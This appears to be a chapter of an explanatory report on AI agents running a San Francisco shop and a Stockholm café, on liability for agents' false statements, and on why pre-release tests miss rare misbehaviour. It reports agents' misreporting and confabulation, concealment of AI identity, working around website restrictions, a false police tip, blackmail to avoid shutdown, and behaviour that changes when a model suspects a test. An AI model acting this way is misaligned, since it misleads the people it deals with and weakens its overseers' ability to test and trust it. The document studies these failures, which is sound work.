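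## 2026: shops with human staff and harm to strangers

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two real businesses in which AI agents hired people, gave them instructions and wrote to tradespeople who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. One agent, Luna, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and another, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm. In the simulations, a false quote or a withheld refund affected only other software, but Luna's and Mona's actions could make real people lose time, money or a job.

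### What Luna decided and what people still did

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive neighbourhood. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna received a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and web access, and was told to set up a shop and run it profitably. Luna chose a "slow life" theme and stocked candles, board games, art prints and books, some of them about the dangers of advanced AI.

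The table follows the division of work described in NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, published when the shop opened.

| | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Ordered the internet service, security system and rubbish collection | Signed the lease |
| Money | Bargained with suppliers and paid by card | Opened the bank account, approved significant purchases |
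| Staff | Wrote the job advertisement, held interviews, chose whom to hire | Told Luna to hire someone, formally employed the staff |
| Stock | Chose the goods | Handled the inventory, cleaned, greeted customers |
| Checkout | Took each order by telephone and set up the payment | Helped customers who got stuck |

Luna sometimes made plans for people without asking them, and one such mistake took up part of a worker's weekend. It booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday, then told Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who was its main human contact, to be there.

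Luna has run on several models. When the shop opened, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the written work, and a cheaper, faster Google model spoke to customers. Reports from August differ on the main model. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8. By December, a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) showed "Claude Fable 5.2" on the shop's screen. If Luna behaves differently now than it did in April, the new model may be the reason.

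### A lease, a studio visit and a job interview

An NBC News reporter phoned Luna days before the opening. Luna said it had ordered tea from a particular vendor and explained why the tea suited the shop, although the shop does not sell tea. Minutes later, Luna emailed a correction and wrote that it tended to make up plausible details "under conversational pressure".

Petersson blamed the voice system. Andon Labs' staff, who knew most about the fault, avoided it by switching to written messages, but customers still had to use the telephone. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGate tried to buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna replied that it did not sell lollipops. The reporter lost only a minute. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the exchange.

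Luna also made false statements in writing. It told NBC News by email that it handled "the full business", including "signing the lease". Stamm said a person had to sign the lease, because some of these documents legally require a handwritten signature and a notary. Luna's claim was a false action report, but it is hard to say whether Luna confabulated or deceived, because nobody has published its reasoning or the records it had available when it wrote the email.

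Nobody seems to have lost money over the lease claim, since the landlord had a human signature, but the claim could still mislead a reader about who is responsible for the premises. Luna made a broader claim to Sherwood News, saying that it owned and operated the shop and that success or failure was "on me". The lease and the money belong to Andon Labs, so the company would bear the loss if the shop failed.

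Luna emailed an art supplier to ask about bulk discounts and wrote that it "would be happy to come by the studio to discuss". If the supplier had accepted, they would have set aside time for a visitor who could not come. The offer resembles the 2025 shopkeeper's promise to deliver orders in a blazer, but Luna did not insist on having a body when challenged. People often end business emails with offers like this, so Luna may have copied the convention.

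Luna's silence about being an AI affected more people than its false statements did. More than 100 people applied for jobs at the shop, and Luna interviewed about 20 of them by video call with its camera off. According to Andon Labs' website, as quoted by Good Morning America, Luna said it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". When an Andon Labs employee asked why the job advertisement did not mention that Luna was an AI, Luna replied that saying so would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones.

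Staying silent falls outside the strict definition of deception, which requires a false statement. But by its own account, Luna expected some people not to apply if they knew it was an AI. Applicants gave up time for an interview they might have declined, and one was confused about why the interviewer would not show its face.

The artist who painted the shop's mural also did not know at first that the client was an AI. They told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna about it. They finished the job, but they avoid using AI on principle and had lost the chance to turn down a client they would not have chosen. They asked for anonymity because they feared Luna might retaliate.

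Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with the country menu on Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs. This could have wasted a painter's time, but it involved no false statement, and ordinary software errors like this need a different fix from invented facts.

### Pay, cameras and schedules

Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at the shop and promises guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote when it launched the shop, adding, "For now." People can therefore overrule Luna on matters such as wages, though they may not always do so.

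SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) summarises a visit by the New York Times, which found that Luna paid two women $2 an hour less than the one man. Luna's explanation was that the man, Felix, had more retail experience.

California's equal pay law allows differences based on experience, so Luna's explanation would be a good defence if true. But it may not be the real reason for the difference. Andon Labs could test this by rerunning the pay decision many times, swapping the applicants' names but keeping their work histories the same. If the higher wage followed the name, Luna's explanation would be a rationalisation, and the women would have been paid less because of their names.

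Luna also receives still images from a security camera. After seeing an employee use a phone during a quiet hour, it wrote stricter phone rules into the staff handbook. Petersson's reaction was that "it feels dystopian". This burdened the workers, whose manager could now check any image at any time and write a rule in response. Customers also had less privacy. Axios describes one who realised Luna was listening when it noted that a reporter was in the shop.

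Other mistakes mainly cost the owner money. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for stock and put them on sale. It also got the staff schedule so wrong that the shop closed for three days, according to Shop Association. Andon Labs lost sales, and anyone who came to the shop on those days made a wasted trip.

Felix's account suggests that the staff prevented some mistakes. He told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to pick it up. Felix sometimes ignored instructions that would have left the sales floor unattended. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

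### A dismissal under a forgotten rule

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. As far as the company knew, no AI manager had done this before.

Luna had written in the handbook that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. An employee late for 17 of 23 shifts would, on average, be late for the third time on about the fourth shift. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it, and Luna usually forgave the lateness. Stan reports that it gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months without taking contractual action.

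*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna approved the trip and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, then to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

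Headlines that credit Luna with the decision therefore leave out that people at Andon Labs prompted it, in words that hinted at the answer, and had the final say. The company acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act. It later replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision, while weaker ones were more hesitant. A replay that asked only for the attendance rule, without the question about fit, would better show what the models would do by themselves.

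The employee was harmed most, by losing a job. But dismissal for such frequent lateness isn't necessarily a side effect of using an agent, and Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. The agent added the long delay and the uneven enforcement. For weeks, Luna's leniency gave the employee reason to think lateness was acceptable. Meanwhile the shop sometimes stayed closed for hours, which lost the owner sales and inconvenienced customers.

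Enforcing the rule earlier might have saved the job, because the first step was a written warning. A manager can treat an employee unfairly by forgetting its own rules, even if it isn't harsh.

Petersson warned that developers were training models to be "more ruthless", and that people might not want to live in a world where such models could fire them. His warning was about future models, and according to Stan he also said that this experiment did not show an AI being more ruthless than a person. Luna's patience also suggests that results from simulations may not carry over to a shop. Other Claude models had readily cheated simulated suppliers, but Luna dealt every day with a person who made excuses and asked for favours, and a tendency to please people would benefit that employee.

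Luna then rushed to find a replacement. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and might have been underqualified. Hiring another unreliable worker would have hurt the owner and the remaining staff.

Some records of the episode are unreliable. The headline of OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the dismissal, but the shop was losing money long before August. The database labels its summary as AI-generated and not representative of the OECD's official views, but a researcher who counted incidents by their headlines would wrongly record the losses as harm caused by the dismissal.

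### Eggs without a stove

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April with an agent running on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent posted job listings, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Human baristas make and serve the coffee.

In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), reports that when the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the café's fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly.

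The owner paid for the food, and the suppliers presumably profited. The advice about the oven was more serious because a barista who trusted it could have been burned. The staff knew enough about eggs to catch Mona's mistake, but they might not have noticed a similar one about an allergen or a cleaning chemical.

The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. By May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection. This is some evidence that working conditions were acceptable, but an inspector would have had little reason to check whether Mona's statements were true.

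### Publicity or research?

Barmann calls Andon Market a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it, although he thinks it could also foreshadow more serious businesses. The muralist similarly told NBC News that such experiments served only the people who ran them.

SFGate's reporter found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. Screens showed that $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. Luna had predicted a profit within three months of opening, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely. The SFGate reporter objected that people still had to approve Luna's decisions and the experiment was not set up to produce proper results.

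In its blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna responded to a sceptical reader who wanted logs that separated its decisions from those of humans. Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consulted "the Board" when tools broke or it was unsure about strategy. This is weak evidence, because Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, and the logs would be much better evidence.

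Petersson told Good Morning America that the founders wanted to show what current models could do and to measure failures that developers might remove from later models. He told NBC News that the alternative was for AI managers to arrive "before anyone has had time to think about the consequences". The founders say they are not trying to show that AI should run shops.

The shop has produced evidence as well as publicity. Reporters, workers and the muralist independently confirmed many of its problems, so readers don't have to rely on Andon Labs' account of them. The critics are right that the shop is weak evidence of how well an agent would run an ordinary business. It is a single shop, the AI model managing it has changed, and many of its customers come because an AI runs it.

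The muralist's objection would remain even if the research were excellent. Researchers normally ask people before experimenting on them, and nobody asked the applicants or the muralist. Telling them at the start that Luna was an AI would have had little downside, and it would have shown how many people are willing to deal with one.

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people have agents run their businesses, with access to email, telephones and bank accounts. The company says Pion will allow many more experiments than it could run itself. Pion also gives the company a product to promote, which strengthens the critics' case. Other owners may not review an agent's decisions as closely as Andon Labs does, or guarantee their staff's pay.

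### Harm from agents that were not running shops

Some of the clearest cases of harm to strangers in 2026 involved agents that were taking tests or doing internal work for AI developers, not running a business. The people affected had even less connection to the agents than the muralist had to Luna.

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

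In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

The spam label probably limited the damage, but Anthropic could not have relied on it. If detectives had believed the tip, they might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. They also had no easy way to discover that a model had sent it, because Anthropic held the record of what the model did. A correction after two months would have come too late to prevent most of that harm.

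"Minimal" may fairly describe the total damage and still leave out what the police objected to. Anthropic has complete logs and specialists who study its models' behaviour. A shop owner with neither would probably take longer to notice that an agent had told an outsider something false, and might never notice.

In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

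### Who answers for an agent's false statement

The best-known ruling on a false statement by a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

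Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

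Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive him, so an owner can't defend against such a claim just by showing that the agent confabulated.

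The customer in the undelivered lunches example would have a good case under this test, because they relied on the agent's confirmation and paid $160 extra for replacements. The caterer's case is weaker, because the agent enquired but never said it had placed an order. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though. It also concerned a chatbot that gave information, whereas a business agent can also spend money and sign people up for work.

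Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. So if Luna orders 1,000 toilet-seat covers, Andon Labs can't refuse to pay the supplier merely because nobody at the company saw the order.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both a shop owner who uses an agent and the company that built its model. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault.

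The dismissed employee would therefore bring any claim against Andon Labs, the legal employer. The company could not defend itself by saying that Luna had decided alone, but it could still argue that the dismissal was fair. Responsibility may be harder to divide with Pion, because different companies could own the business, supply the platform and train the model.

Legal responsibility also does little about small losses. Suppose each of the 20 people Luna interviewed spent an hour on the interview and values that hour at $40. Together they lost $800 worth of time, but none of them would sue over $40. Luna's claim about the lease would not support a lawsuit, since nobody seems to have relied on it.

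A larger case may show how courts treat harm that an agent's developer did not intend. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Those agents were not running a business either, but if a shop agent harmed a stranger, the same question of whether the harm was foreseeable would arise. The answer would depend partly on what the owner and the developer could have learned by testing the agent first.

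## Why tests before release miss these behaviours

Whether a court considers an agent's misconduct foreseeable will depend partly on what testing could have revealed. The people who ran the shops have described what they expected, which provides some evidence on this.

### What people expected and what happened

In June 2025, Anthropic expected better scaffolding and better models to fix most of the failures in its first shop. It was largely right about ordinary trading. By the end of the year, the agent running the shop found goods reliably and set sensible prices, and the shop rarely lost money in any week.

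But this expectation covered only failures that Anthropic had already seen. The rebuilt shop produced new ones, such as an illegal onion contract and a vote that made an employee chief executive. In December 2025, Anthropic still suspected that many of the problems came from training that made its models act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to a simulated customer about a refund, a fault that an owner prepared for an overgenerous shopkeeper would not have been watching for.

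Andon Labs also wrongly assumed that a newer model would earn more in its tests. Petersson recalled in a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair that when Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, the company therefore first suspected a problem with the benchmark.

### Five clean runs prove little

Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 200. A developer who tests it five times has a 97.5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.995 to the power of 5).

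At 95% confidence, five clean runs can't rule out any rate of the behaviour up to 45%. If the true rate were 45%, all five runs would still be clean about 5% of the time.

| Clean test runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-200 behaviour | Highest true rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 95% | 26% |
| 25 | 88% | 11% |
| 60 | 74% | 5% |
| 600 | 5% | 0.5% |

Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs runs each model about ten times and that each run uses hundreds of millions of tokens. At that rate, 600 runs would take at least 60 billion tokens. If 10,000 shops used the agent for a year, about 50 would have the problem.

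When a host of the podcast suggested that some of the findings were anecdotal, Petersson replied that the sample size depends on what you count. He said that a run contains a huge number of decisions, and that Claude models had misbehaved in them repeatedly. This is a good answer for common behaviour but works less well for rare behaviour, because the decisions in one run share a history and aren't independent.

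Survey statisticians have a standard correction that can be applied to correlated decisions. If each run contains *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, dividing the total number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* gives the number of independent decisions that would provide the same information. Five runs with 200 refund requests each give 1,000 decisions. These are equivalent to about ten independent decisions if the correlation is 0.5, and about 330 if it is 0.01.

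### The same agent on two different paths

The correlation can be high because small chance differences can lead runs in different directions. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so two copies of an agent with identical instructions soon write different things. The difference rarely matters in a short chat, but in a business one copy may happen to check the inventory just before a delivery and start accusing the supplier, while the other checks just after it and stocks the machine.

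Suppose 10% of runs take the first path and each produces 100 accusations, while the other runs produce none. Although the average is ten accusations per run, five test runs will contain no accusations 59% of the time. The runs in Chen and colleagues' experiments with stored records split in much the same way.

A real business can't be rerun under the same conditions with a different model, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". By early June 2026, the Stockholm café had lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Andon Labs replaced the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Results then improved slightly. But Gemini had run the café during its opening publicity, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand, and GPT-5.5 took over in quieter conditions, so the results don't show how the two models would have performed in the same period.

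### Customers outside the simulation

The first vending simulation replaced customers with a formula that calculated sales from prices and weather. When Andon Labs moved almost the same code into Anthropic's office, it expected the agent to study which snacks sold best and adjust its stock. Instead, people used Slack to order specialty items, which Andon Labs had not planned for. Backlund explained to Latent Space that "Humans are just out of distribution", meaning that they behave unlike anything the agent encountered in the simulation.

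During the vote on a name for the shop's manager, one participant persuaded the agent that he was in touch with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that every Apple employee supported his suggestion. The agent credited the name with 164,000 votes. A designer of simulated customers might include one who asks for a discount, but probably not one who claims to have the support of every Apple employee.

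Some gaps arise because a simulation leaves out conditions that the real business faces, not because of trickery. When Andon Labs asked the café's GPT agent to justify its opening hours, the agent looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. Vending simulations would not have exposed this mistake, because a vending machine doesn't close.

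More realistic tests are harder to score. *Business Arena* (2026), which builds a simulated marketplace from real data, describes this as the central tension in business simulations. Real markets have hidden information, changing conditions and no single right course of action. A simplified market makes scoring easier but leaves out much of what makes business difficult.

### When the model suspects a test

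Even a simulation with realistic customers can give misleading results if the model recognises it as one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of its judgements.

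A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. GPT-5.2's reasoning traces showed suspicion of being evaluated 26.8% of the time in a set of tests for scheming, but never in ordinary coding tests, which it could identify just as easily when asked.

Models' thoughts about being tested can change their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' reasoning. Covert misconduct increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The talk also reports that the rate of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in later experimental models.

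These results suggest that tests make models look better than they are, since a model that suspects a safety test has a reason to behave well. Business simulations may instead make them look worse, because a model that suspects its customers are simulated has less reason to pay them. Claude Fable 5 gave that reason for skipping a payment, and another model behaved worse after Andon Labs told it that it was in a simulation. So a developer can't assume that a model will behave either better or worse in real use than in the test.

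In other tests, suspecting an evaluation seems to make no difference to how agents behave. *Trilemma* (2026) studied groups of agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task. In the main runs with openly available models, about 90 of 350 agents showed signs of suspecting an evaluation. Among the agents in a position to deceive, those that suspected a test were as likely to deceive as the rest, and they did it in the same ways.

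This is weaker evidence than the editing experiment, because *Trilemma* compares agents that happened to suspect a test with agents that didn't. The comparison also relies on what the models wrote, and an agent may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Still, it is a reason not to attribute every surprising result to test awareness.

### A release that reverses the last one

A test result also stops applying when the model changes. Andon Labs published its favourable report on Opus 4.8's honesty in May 2026, and twelve days later it called Fable 5 "a step back toward the earlier models". Within two weeks, a shop owner who chose Claude because of the May report and accepted the June upgrade would have had an agent that behaved differently.

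Petersson offered a partial explanation for the drop in Opus 4.8's earnings: he said Anthropic's safety report for the model mentioned removing a part of its training meant to teach business skills. If he is right, a developer's decision about one part of training can affect how an agent runs a shop, while the owner sees only a new version number. But Anthropic changes many things between models, so this doesn't show that removing the training caused the drop, let alone the better conduct.

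### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

Researchers have made some progress in predicting behaviour that a test doesn't show. A prompt with a 1% chance of triggering bad behaviour will usually look safe if the tester tries it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability of bad behaviour for each prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's word probabilities.

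They then model how the risk of the worst prompts grows with the size of the test. In their model, −log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, where *p* is the probability of the behaviour for the riskiest prompt expected among them. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.034% chance of triggering the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so testing ten times as many prompts halved the logarithm. Extending this pattern gives −2 at 10,000 prompts, a probability of 13.5%, and −1 at 100,000 prompts, a probability of 37%. The developer can therefore predict a serious problem at 100,000 prompts even though nearly every answer in the test was harmless.

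Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 prompts requesting dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the risk among 90,000 such prompts. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is crude, but it could distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred one.

An experiment closer to business agents used 100,000 sets of instructions to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet different personalities and jobs, including sales. The model then chose between two actions, such as accepting or refusing a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one.

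Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations. Their method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will meet in use, an assumption that failed in Anthropic's office. A developer could adapt the method by collecting 1,000 saved moments when a customer asks for a refund and sampling the agent's next reply many times at each one. That would estimate the risk of a false promise over far more refund requests than it tested, as long as real customers asked in similar ways.

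### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reuse real prompts instead of inventing them. They take conversations that users had with an older model, delete the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools, and the share of bad answers is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. The same grader later examines real conversations with the released model, so the company can see how wrong the forecast was.

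Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use. The replays were hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the replays correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. The typical forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

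The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse and concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their biggest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

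The replays also failed a test that the researchers had set in advance, which was to predict a new model's behaviour better than assuming it would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers had expected the replays to pass, but overall they did not, because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were more accurate than that assumption for eight. They are therefore most useful when a new release behaves differently from its predecessor, which is also when an owner most needs a warning.

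OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate is extremely rare in a chat, but missing it is a serious limitation when an agent runs a shop. A simulated year of running a vending machine takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the behaviour would affect between 1.5% and 3% of such years.

The method also replaces only one answer, while everything before it comes from the older model. So the test can't reveal a false belief that the new model would have formed on day three and acted on for months. The old history may also influence the new model, since Menon and colleagues found that some models continued the goal drift of the agent they took over from.

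Replaying an agent's work with a new model also risks deleting real files or sending real messages. Williams and colleagues tested a solution on 120,000 records of coding agents used by OpenAI staff. A second model simulated the results of the new agent's commands, using the original record, a copy of the code, past results and read-only access to online services. Another model then tried to pick the real record from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

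A realistic test would be harder to build for an agent that runs a shop than for one that writes code. Testers can copy the code, which largely determines what a command will return, but they have no file that determines how a supplier will answer a new offer.

### Copying a business partway through

Andon Labs is trying to make single episodes repeatable. It copies a real agent with its full history and lets the copy continue in a simulation. Petersson says these copies are much less likely to notice that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns, but he gives no figures.

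Andon Labs used this method after an AI radio presenter running on Gemini played "Erika", a marching song of Nazi Germany's army, at a listener's request. The company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though with only 25 trials each, their true rate could still be as high as 11%. In some traces, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care but still played it.

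This measures how often a behaviour occurs, but only after somebody has noticed it once. The method could be more useful before an owner changes models. The owner could make 25 copies of the current shop, put the new model in charge of each and read the messages it sends suppliers over the next simulated month. Longer runs would depend more on simulated people, which would bring back the old problem.

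At the end of his talk, Petersson asked a fresh copy of the San Francisco shop's agent whether it was in a simulation. It answered that it ran a real store on Union Street. He took this as a sign that the agent had not noticed it was in a simulation. This is weak evidence, since an agent that suspected it was in one could give the same answer.

### Can anyone predict the types of failure?

A more hopeful view is that the broad types of misbehaviour can now be predicted, even if single episodes can't. In August 2025, Andon Labs was monitoring its vending machines for power-seeking, deception, reward hacking, scams on customers and inappropriate emails. Within a year, its simulated agents had lied about refunds, invented quotes and planned to make a competitor dependent on them. Nobody had predicted the lie about refunding a Snickers bar, but it was a form of deception, which Andon Labs was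 monitoring for.

OpenAI's data also support this view. Across the GPT-5 releases it studied, calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment the company knew of in ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues calculate that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. However, they made that calculation afterwards, and it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

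A list of broad types of failure can seem to predict more than it does. "Deception" covers a false refund, an invented quote and a hidden shipment, so almost any dishonest act would count as a correct prediction. New types also keep appearing. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four failures beyond those they reported a year earlier, when models in test scenarios blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The new failures are sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. Sabotage and fraud would fit most existing lists of risks, but few shop owners would have thought to check whether a model coaches whistleblowers.

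The evidence therefore favours the hopeful view about which types of behaviour will occur, but not about how often. A stricter test would follow OpenAI's example and state figures in advance, such as how many of a shop agent's next 1,000 refund promises will be false. Owners need such figures to decide whether to use an agent, because one false promise in 1,000 and one in ten call for different decisions.

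Some precautions only require knowing the type of behaviour, though. A program that compares every promised refund with the payment records will catch a false promise whether the agent forgot, confabulated or lied. In another case, Luna was asked why its San Francisco shop was closed one weekend and replied that it was giving the team a break while the business was in its early phase. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna had lost track of its scheduling tool and made up the explanation afterwards. Nobody could have predicted that explanation, but a routine comparison with the schedule would have exposed it, because Luna had assigned staff to work that weekend.
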